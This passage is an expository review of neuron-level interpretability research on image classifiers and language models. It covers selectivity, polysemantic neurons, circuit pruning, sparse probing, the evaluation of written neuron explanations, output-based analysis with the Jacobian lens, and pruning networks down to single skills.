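loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. With α = −1, average selectivity in a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a CIFAR-10 network, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while reducing accuracy by roughly 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested on the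 reduced ImageNet, to about 25% with α = 5.

A network could reduce the penalty on selectivity by rotating its features, as in the pair of neurons that carry the sum and the difference of two features. Each neuron would be less selective, but a simple combination of neurons would be as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. Rotation therefore does not explain the whole effect.

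These results do not contradict the finding about the bed neuron. The scene classifier relied on that neuron after training, but a different training objective might have produced a network that recognised bedrooms without one. The results show that we cannot conclude a task requires selective neurons just because a network trained on it has them.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a neuron has a single meaning. A CIFAR-10 neuron that detects fur and responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses would have a selectivity of only (1 − 3/9)/(1 + 3/9) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to cats and cars and to nothing else would score (1 − 1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.8. The polysemantic neuron therefore scores as more specialised than the monosemantic fur detector. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and that their findings might not extend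 to selectivity for features.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known neuron of this second kind is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The evidence included feature visualization, which starts from a noise image and repeatedly adjusts it to make a neuron respond more strongly. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron was responding to a subtle feature shared by cats and cars.

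Neurons with several meanings make it harder to trace a computation. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another such neuron, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. They suggested that superposition causes neurons to have several meanings.

Top-activating images alone cannot show whether a neuron has two meanings or one meaning that people have overlooked. Looking at how the network computes the neuron's response is more informative.

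### Pruning a network to the connections that drive one neuron

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, proposed a way to test whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects one shared feature or combines two separate ones. If the feature is shared, the same connections should produce both responses, so pruning could not delete one response and keep the other. If the neuron combines two features, each response should have connections of its own.

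Their method prunes connections, not neurons. A filter contains one small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each neuron in the layer below, so each kernel is a connection between two neurons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target neuron and a set of images.
2. Run the images through the network and score every kernel that leads to the target, directly or through other layers.
3. Keep the kernels with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, without any further training.
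4. Compare the target's activations before and after pruning.

The score that worked best is close to the first-order attribution described earlier, but it measures the effect on the target neuron instead of on the network's output. At each position in the image, it multiplies the kernel's contribution *a* by the rate at which the target's activation *f* changes with that contribution, and takes the absolute value:

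score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

The researchers add up the scores over all the images. Because of the absolute value, kernels that suppress the target count as much as kernels that excite it.

Hamblin and colleagues first tested whether small circuits could reproduce a neuron's behaviour in general. They pruned circuits for 60 neurons in each of several ImageNet classifiers, using 2,000 random images, and measured the correlation between the original and pruned activations. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than choosing those with the largest weights. In an AlexNet whose training pushed groups of weights towards zero, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 even after losing half of their kernels. Results varied much more at stronger pruning, but some neurons' activations stayed highly correlated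 with the originals when only 0.1% of their kernels remained. For one neuron, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough. This neuron appeared to respond mainly to a magenta dot, although its feature visualization suggested something far more complex.

The correlation can overstate how closely a circuit reproduces the original activations, because a circuit whose activations are all ten times too small still has a correlation of 1. For polysemantic neurons, Hamblin and colleagues instead measured the absolute difference from the original activations.

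They most closely studied neuron 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the same AlexNet. It responded most strongly to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned the network once with scores from the terrier images and once with scores from the metal images. Each circuit preserved the neuron's responses to its own category even when it was quite small, but lost the responses to the other category much earlier in pruning. The two circuits used similar kernels in the first layer, which detects simple patterns such as edges, and diverged in later layers.

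A control experiment rules out one simple explanation, that any two small circuits will respond to different images. The researchers mixed the terrier and metal images, split them randomly into two halves, and pruned a circuit for each half. The two circuits shared most of their kernels, and each worked about as well on the other half's images as on its own.

The result shows that attribution can separate meanings that a ranking of neurons would merge. If a researcher ranked this layer's neurons by their activation on terriers, and then on metal cylinders, the same neuron would be near the top of both lists. Scoring the connections shows that its responses to the two come from different computations, which the rankings would not reveal.

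Separate circuits are weaker evidence of separate features, however. In another experiment in the same paper, Hamblin and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to detect concentric circles, and pruned the network to preserve the neuron's response to a single arc. The resulting circuit still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Two circuits for different angles shared less than 10% of their kernels, yet most people would call a circle one feature. Different parts of one feature can have different circuits, so the test is more conclusive when it fails to separate two responses than when it succeeds.

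The researchers also chose the terrier-and-metal neuron by searching for neurons for which the images that activate them most strongly fall into distinct groups, so it may not be typical. They ran the same analysis on a neuron that responded to monkey faces and written text. Their example of cats and cars was hypothetical.

### Splitting a neuron into virtual neurons

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use attribution to divide a neuron's responses without first deciding what the categories are. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer of a classifier, they collect the 100 images that activate it most. For each image, they calculate how much every neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to the activation of the target neuron *k*:

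Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where A stands for activation. This gives each image a list of attributions, one for every neuron in the layer below. A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorts the images into groups with similar lists. Each group defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to its own.

Suppose a neuron adds up the activations of a whisker detector and a headlight detector in the layer below. A photograph of a cat activates the whisker detector at 2 and the headlight detector at 0, and a photograph of a car does the reverse. The neuron's activation is 2 in both cases, but its attributions to the two detectors distinguish the photographs, because they are (2, 0) for the cat and (0, 2) for the car.

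In a ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, Dreyer and colleagues' method split some neurons into clearly different subjects, such as lipstick and wild boar. Other splits were subtler, such as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. Some neurons appeared to have only one meaning, such as one that responded to coral.

To evaluate the splits, the researchers cropped each image to the part that mattered for the neuron's response and used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the crops were. In a good split, crops are similar within each group and different between groups. By this measure, clustering the attributions worked better than clustering the activations of the whole layer, and almost as well as clustering the crops themselves with DINOv2, another image model. The activations were less useful because they reflect everything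 in the picture. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contained aeroplanes or boats, which changed the layer's activations and were irrelevant to that neuron's response.

The experimenter chooses the number of groups, and k-means will divide a neuron in two even if it has only one meaning. The method also traces back only one layer. If the whisker and headlight detectors both fed an intermediate neuron, and only that neuron fed the target, the attributions for cats and cars would be identical. CLIP measures whether crops look alike, which doesn't show whether the network treats them alike. A cat's face and a car's front would be far apart in CLIP even if the neuron responded to a shape they shared.

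### A second reading of InceptionV1

In October 2026 Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in an essay that researchers had misread the evidence from InceptionV1. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the new account is that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and that round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppress it.

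The essay largely blames feature visualization for the earlier reading. ImageNet contains many pictures of animals, and optimising an image for the strongest possible response tends to add whiskers and fur. According to 高, Cammarata adjusted the method so that the synthetic images activated the network more like real photographs do, and also examined the inputs that most suppress each neuron.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata found none that did. 高 reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. These include cars seen from the front, so the connection would be ordinary computation.

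Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, and attributes this to an architecture that made learning difficult in the deep layers. After architectural improvements, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata cites ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, as an example of a modern architecture with such results. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron in a smaller version might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

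Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, the process behind the "do it yourself" neuron, as an explanation for neurons that still look like mixtures. In 高's visual example, a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers may come to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and reports that even its least legible neurons expanded step by step to neighbouring features.

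If this is right, a neuron that survives pruning could be easier to understand than the superposition account implies, though a researcher might have to follow it through training to find what links its responses. However, the 99–100% figure comes from retrained networks with better architectures. It is evidence that polysemantic neurons are not inevitable in a network of that size, but it does not show what the neurons in the original InceptionV1 represent.

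The V-shape claim is about the original network, and researchers could test it directly. *Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, including responses to synthetic drawings and a version of the circuit with hand-set weights. If the V-shape claim is correct, a drawing of a plain V, without fur or metal, should strongly activate neuron 4e:55. Hamblin and colleagues' method offers another test. If a circuit pruned to preserve the neuron's response to cats always preserved its response to cars too, that would be good evidence for a shared feature.

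InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the neuron outputs zero whether an image suppresses it slightly or strongly. The round shapes that suppress it may help explain what it computes before the ReLU, but later layers receive no information from it about how round those shapes were.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. As 高 describes the experiment, Cammarata cut an early layer, which includes the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10, with no bypass around the layer, and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader, rather than having the jumbled meanings that would be expected from superposition. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

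This is less decisive than it sounds, because superposition does not always appear when a network has more features than dimensions. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, it did not appear when every feature was present in every input. Curves and edges occur in nearly every photograph, though not at every position, so an early visual layer may be close to that case. A late layer that represents many rare objects would be a harder test.

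The experiment also does not show what pruning does to a trained network, because the ten neurons developed together during a new round of training. Deleting 470 neurons from the original layer would leave ten of the old, narrow detectors, and a detector for one angle would not automatically begin responding to other angles.

Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay established. The news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

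### Neurons compared with learned directions

Even if most neurons have a meaning, other directions in the same layer might be easier to understand or account for more of what the network does. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the most important neurons in AlexNet with the most important principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

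Relatively few components accounted for much of the variation in the activations, and these components also strongly affected the network's output. In a user study, people found them significantly more interpretable than the neurons. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should not be based on neurons.

In AlexNet, even the top neurons gave a less complete picture than the top components, which is a reason for caution when selecting neurons by importance. But a rare feature contributes very little to variation, just as it does to overall accuracy, so the leading components can miss it entirely. AlexNet also dates from 2012, and the finding is compatible with Cammarata's view that older architectures produced messier neurons.

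Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison with people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 participants for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who met their requirements. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

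Other participants did the same task with elements of a learned dictionary. To build it, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated a neuron and found ten patterns of activity across the layer whose weighted sums approximated the layer's activations. They used the pattern that was most often the strongest on those images.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary elements |
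|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, if all the strongly activating images showed fish and all the contrasting ones showed monkeys, a participant could choose the right answer without noticing what the neuron detected. For the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from similar categories, though they say this only partly solved the problem. Participants performed better with dictionary elements from deeper layers, but the corresponding trend for neurons was not statistically significant.

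Participants recognised the pattern well above chance in both conditions, and the conditions differed by 4 to 9 points. These scores do not support the idea that neurons are hopeless to interpret. Neither network is one of the modern architectures in Cammarata's essay, so the experiments do not test the 99–100% figure.

Measurements by Colin and colleagues suggest that single neurons don't fully capture what these layers represent. They scored how concentrated each dictionary element was on one neuron, from 0 for an even spread over the whole layer to 1 for a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, an element spread evenly over about 195 of them would score 0.40. Deleting one of those neurons would remove about 0.5% of the element, and keeping only one would preserve about 0.5%. The actual elements were probably spread less evenly, and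 a dictionary with only ten elements may favour broad patterns.

There is also conflicting evidence about learned directions. According to 高, Cammarata found that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Colin and colleagues used a different kind of dictionary and different networks, so both findings could be correct.

The human task measures how easily people can see what a set of images has in common, which may favour narrow patterns over the ones the network uses. Suppose a neuron detects V shapes and its strongest images include foxes, flames and cars. A dictionary element that picked out only the foxes would be much easier to recognise, so participants would score higher on it even if the later layers used V shapes in general. Attribution scores did not clearly favour dictionary elements or neurons. In ResNet50 the elements and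 their matching neurons were about equally important to the output, and in VGG16 the elements were slightly more important.

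## Language-model neurons chosen because they respond to a concept

Unlike ImageNet photographs, ordinary text doesn't come with class labels. To find a neuron for French or positive sentiment, researchers first label the text themselves, then look for neurons whose activations match the labels. They call a neuron salient if it ranks high for a concept, and often name it after that concept. Whether the name fits depends on what else activates the neuron and how the neuron affects the output.

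### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so it may predict the property accurately without pointing to any neuron in particular. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited each probe to *k* neurons:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

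Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the weights and the constant *b*. With k = 1, the probe finds the neuron that best separates text with the property from text without it.

Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples, too many to test one by one. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of text. They then trained a probe on these neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated these two steps until *k* were left. They applied the method to seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and probed for more than 100 properties, such as the programming language of a file or a person's occupation.

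Which neuron a probe selects depends on the comparison text. If a researcher looks for a politician neuron by comparing politicians' names with random words, the selected neuron may respond to people in general. If the comparison text contains only other people's names, the selected neuron may respond to anything political.

A neuron can also score well on the test while activating mostly on something else. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were on section headings.

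The gap comes from how common the property is. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens in titles and 0.1% of all other tokens. On a test set with equal numbers of title and non-title tokens, 99.9% of its firings are on titles and its F1 score is 0.97. In a collection of text where one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, only 49% of its firings are on titles.

### Context neurons

Some neurons matched their labels much more closely. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in French text, Go code, or US patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword, so it may help the model distinguish uses of the same token.

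The researchers tested these neurons by setting each one to zero and measuring the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. The loss rose in the context the neuron responds to and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing one French neuron from the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average, while removing a single neuron from the largest model raised it by only 0.2%.

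The effect shrank roughly 40-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of neurons grew 44-fold, from about 12,000 to about 524,000. The close match may be a coincidence. The effect may be small in the larger model because other neurons carry the same information, rather than because the neuron responds less cleanly to French. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probes can overlook such neurons. Once a probe has one good French neuron, a second adds little to its accuracy.

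Even the clean cases had exceptions. The French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons stopped firing inside comments. Of the neurons that seemed to pick out players of a particular sport, the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada, and the others responded to anything about their sport.

Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. For a neuron that responds to French, someone would have to decide what counts as French and then check billions of tokens. A second feature could also be so rare that random samples and averages miss it, like feature R in the three-neuron example.

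### Neurons that fire on unrelated word pairs

Early layers looked very different. A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such compounds and, for each one, found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of the two words.

On a wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Naming this neuron from a probe for "prime factors" would therefore have produced a different label than naming it from its top-activating examples, and both labels would have left out most of what it responds to.

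No single neuron identified "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations did so almost perfectly. In a simplified example, suppose "social security" activates each of the three neurons at 1, while another phrase activates the first at 2 and the others at 0. The first neuron responds more strongly to the other phrase, but the sum is higher for "social security" (3 versus 2). If we delete the second neuron, both sums are 2 and no longer distinguish the phrases.

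A probe can need several neurons even without superposition. A model could represent living female footballers with three neurons that each have one meaning (living, female and football), and a probe would need all three to identify these players well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked at the weights. In a simple theoretical model of superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive when an input matches only partly. The first quarter of the layers showed this pattern much more than the rest.

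### Testing written explanations

Because naming neurons by hand is slow, Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 0.6% of the neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations.

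They first checked whether each neuron fired on what its explanation described and on nothing else. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the words and phrases it fired on fitted the explanation. One neuron's explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years", but in the test sentences it fired on 1959 and not on 2003. Even among these 300 explanations, those with higher scores from GPT-4 were no more accurate.

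The scoring method explains why. Of the ten pieces of text used, five were the neuron's strongest examples and five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is given the explanation "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if a random piece of text contains "2001". If one piece in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

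Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which is strict, since a neuron may be weakly active on many inputs without much effect on the output. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, attribute part of the problem to polysemanticity, arguing that methods for explaining a neuron in a single pass work poorly when it responds to several distinct concepts. Newer methods also do better. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. A judge model could then use the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text.

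In the same study, Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the 16 neurons whose explanations were closest to a given concept. These probes got an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for probes on 16 random neurons from the same layer. When random neurons do almost as well, a probe's success on selected neurons does not show that those neurons have a special role.

### Testing whether the explained neurons matter

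The second test was an intervention. Suppose an explanation links a neuron to years, and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, records the neuron's activation, and inserts it into the original run. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001.

Huang and colleagues applied this method to tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They replaced increasingly large groups of neurons, chosen by explanation, by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences, or at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did no better than the random ones, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

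Neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So selecting neurons by what they respond to can find ones that matter, but the written explanations had lost much of that information.

The groups, though, contained hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This is evidence that a concept such as "year" isn't stored in one neuron. A single neuron could still contribute, because one that supplied a tenth of the necessary change would also fail this test.

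### Does responding to two classes make a neuron polysemantic?

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) rank neurons by their mean absolute activation over all the text in a class and call the top 30% salient. They count a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept. In GPT-2, the salient sets for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%.

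Their "neurons" are the coordinates of a whole layer's output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP block. This vector has no privileged basis, so we cannot use the overlap to judge how polysemantic the MLP neurons are.

The overlap is also weak evidence of polysemanticity in the coordinates themselves. Two random selections of 30% would already share about 30% of their members, and there are at least three ways to get more without any coordinate having two unrelated meanings:

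- A coordinate may be large on all text. In GPT-2, coordinate 675 was in the top 5% for all four classes of a news dataset, but its activations in the four classes overlapped completely. It is salient for every class and cannot tell any of them apart.
- The classes have a lot in common. Every IMDB text is a film review, so a coordinate that represents "film review" would be salient for both positive and negative ones.
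- The ranking ignores signs. If a coordinate is about +5 on positive reviews and −5 on negative ones, its average absolute activation is 5 in both classes. It would count as polysemantic even though it measures one thing, sentiment, almost perfectly.

A better test would compare unrelated concepts, subtract each coordinate's usual activation, and keep the sign.

### Different concepts in different ranges

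Haider and colleagues also looked at how strongly a salient coordinate responds to each concept. For one concept, the activations usually form a bell curve, and different concepts often have curves with different centres. They propose assigning a concept to a range of activations instead of to the whole coordinate:

range = μ ± 2.5σ

where μ is the coordinate's average activation on text about the concept and σ is the standard deviation. If the curve is normal, the range covers about 98.8% of the activations.

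Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but their measurements vary widely. In BERT, an older language model, 86% of the comparisons between topics in an encyclopedia dataset had an overlap below 25%. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 4% of the comparisons between emotions had an overlap that low, and 76% had an overlap above 50%. They acknowledge that the ranges cannot separate the concepts completely.

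To test the ranges, they tried to make a model fail on one class without harming its accuracy on the others. They set the salient coordinates to zero either on all text or only when an activation fell within the target concept's range. They used the top 50% of coordinates in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama, always in the second-to-last layer. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

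| Model | Dataset | Target class, whole coordinate | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole coordinate | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama | News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama | Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
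| Llama | Encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Limiting the deletion to a range did about the same damage to the target class and less to the others. In Llama, it also did less harm to general text prediction. But Llama still lost 48 to 66 points on the classes the researchers wanted to preserve, so the deletion was far from selective.

Some of the advantage follows from the design. On text about the target concept, nearly every activation falls within the range, so both methods delete almost the same things. On other text, the range method deletes less, so it would do better even on a coordinate with only one meaning. For example, if the sentiment coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in each class, the range for positive reviews is 2.5 to 7.5. Deleting only activations in that range leaves the activations on negative reviews unchanged, while deleting the whole coordinate erases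 both. The experiment shows that the strength of an activation carries information about the class, which a list of salient neurons leaves out, but it does not show that the coordinate contains several features.

Haider and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing which coordinates to delete. On the emotions dataset, deleting the 30% of GPT-2's coordinates with the largest average activations lowered accuracy on the target class by 73.5 points. Deleting the 30% with the largest weights in a probe trained to recognise emotions lowered it by only 5.2 points. But deleting the largest activations also changes the vector the most, so the larger drop may partly reflect general disruption.

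### Reading what a neuron adds

All of these methods choose or describe a neuron by its input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at its output, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. They therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context.

Scoring the vocabulary with the output vector, as Avrahamy and colleagues do, captures only the neuron's direct effect. Later layers also read the residual stream and respond to what the neuron has added. To include these indirect effects, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It works in three steps:

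1. For a given prompt, calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token would change the final residual stream at that token and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over many tokens and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix *J* for each layer.
3. Multiply the vector of interest by *J*, normalise the result, and multiply it by the matrix *W* that scores the vocabulary.

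For a neuron with output vector *v*, the scores are, apart from the normalisation,

scores = W J v

The words with the highest scores are the ones that the neuron tends to make the model say, now or later in the text.

The effect is only a tendency because *J* is an average over contexts. Suppose that adding *v* raises the score for "John" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the other half. The J-lens gives an effect of 1, which is the average across contexts but not the actual effect in any of them. Some tokens also have gradients so erratic that they corrupt the average, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

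*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists further limits of the J-lens. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model. It also misses most of the features a model represents. A neuron could therefore have a tidy list of words and still contribute something that none of them describes.

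### Unrelated inputs, one output

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both password cracking and the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Its output is consistent, because it promotes "John" in both contexts. A label based on only one of these inputs would miss the other.

Finding that name requires checking the sign of the neuron's activation. Llama's neurons have gates, and this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector *v*. It therefore promotes the words with the lowest scores for *v*. Someone who read only the top of the list for *v* would see the words that the neuron suppresses.

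In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron's contribution combined two unrelated concepts about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence that many neurons that look mixed when judged by their inputs have a clear effect on the output.

However, the 99% figure counts cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A gated neuron might promote "John" when it subtracts its vector and "lettuce" when it adds that vector. Each case would involve only one concept, even though the neuron promotes two. Cammarata's 90% estimate has the same limitation.

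The result also doesn't contradict the evidence from word pairs. The neurons that fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" were in early layers, where the J-lens works worst. A neuron there also adds the same vector for both phrases, but that vector may make sense only when combined with the vectors other neurons add, as with the three "social security" neurons. The "John" neuron is in layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where one would expect a neuron's effect to look like a word.

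Conversely, a neuron can respond consistently to one simple input but have effects on the output that suggest two roles. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons mostly raise the probability of tokens with capital letters, such as "However" and "Finally", and lower the probability of tokens without them. But they also promote "amazon" and "wordpress", apparently because a full stop can be part of a web address.

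Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, researchers can compare neurons from different layers by their outputs, even when the inputs that activate them have little in common.

Facts are harder to locate because they are usually spread over many neurons, but Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, a fact about the author of the fourth Gospel might depend on separate neurons for John, the apostles and the Bible. Even if an attribution method correctly ranked the "John" neuron first for that fact, calling it the neuron for who wrote the Gospel would be a mistake, because it does the same thing in text about cracking passwords.

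## Concepts and skills removed by deleting neurons

If a selected group of neurons is the feature it is named after, deleting the group should permanently remove that feature and nothing else. The "John" neuron would probably fail this test as a record of who wrote the fourth Gospel, because deleting it should also weaken "John" in text about password cracking.

### Two skills in one small network

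Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to cut a general network down to a single skill. They first invented a task whose skills they could list. Each input has 18 task bits and 6 control bits, and each control bit selects three task bits of its own. The network must output whether the number of ones among the selected task bits is odd or even. Subtask {0} uses three task bits because only control bit 0 is on, while subtask {0,1,2} uses nine because control bits 0, 1 and 2 are on.

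The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of subtasks. One family contained {0}, {1}, {2} and their combination {0,1,2}, and the other contained {3}, {4}, {5} and {3,4,5}. The families share no task bits, so a network could conceivably handle each with its own neurons.

The aim was to keep {0,1,2} and lose {3,4,5}. Michaud and colleagues ablated each neuron in turn and scored it by the effect on the loss:

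score = |average loss on {0,1,2} with the neuron − average loss without it|

They then deleted neurons from the lowest score upwards. Accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training on that subtask could restore it even in quite heavily pruned networks. The researchers pruned until this training could no longer bring accuracy back to 98%, then checked performance on {3,4,5}. In many networks, a little training partly restored it.

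Whether a network lost {3,4,5} for good depended on the random seed, even with the same task and pruning rule. When Michaud and colleagues scored every neuron on every subtask, some neurons had high scores for subtasks from both families. Keeping such a neuron preserves part of the unwanted skill, and deleting it damages the wanted one. They add that a more sophisticated pruning rule than their simple one might separate the skills better.

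They argue that 1,000 steps are too few to learn a combined subtask from scratch, so a quick recovery means some of the mechanism survived. Their training experiments support this. In a larger version of the task, where the combination covers 16 bits, none of 40 networks trained on the combination alone learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple subtasks, 27 of 40 learned it. The recovery training used only about five million examples, but it was done on the nine-bit version of the task, which is easier.

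However, the same experiments suggest that the complete circuit for {3,4,5} may not have survived. A network that had kept {3}, {4} and {5} but lost their combination would only need to learn how to combine three values, which is far easier than starting from nine bits. The recovery is therefore good evidence that parts of the skill remained, but not that all of it did.

### Gathering a skill into fewer neurons

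Michaud and colleagues could make the skills separable by training the network further on {0,1,2} with an added penalty, known as group lasso:

penalty = λ × (sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when the weights are concentrated in a few neurons. If the squared weights add up to 1 and all belong to one neuron, the sum of the square roots is 1. If four neurons share them equally, it is 4 × √0.25 = 2.

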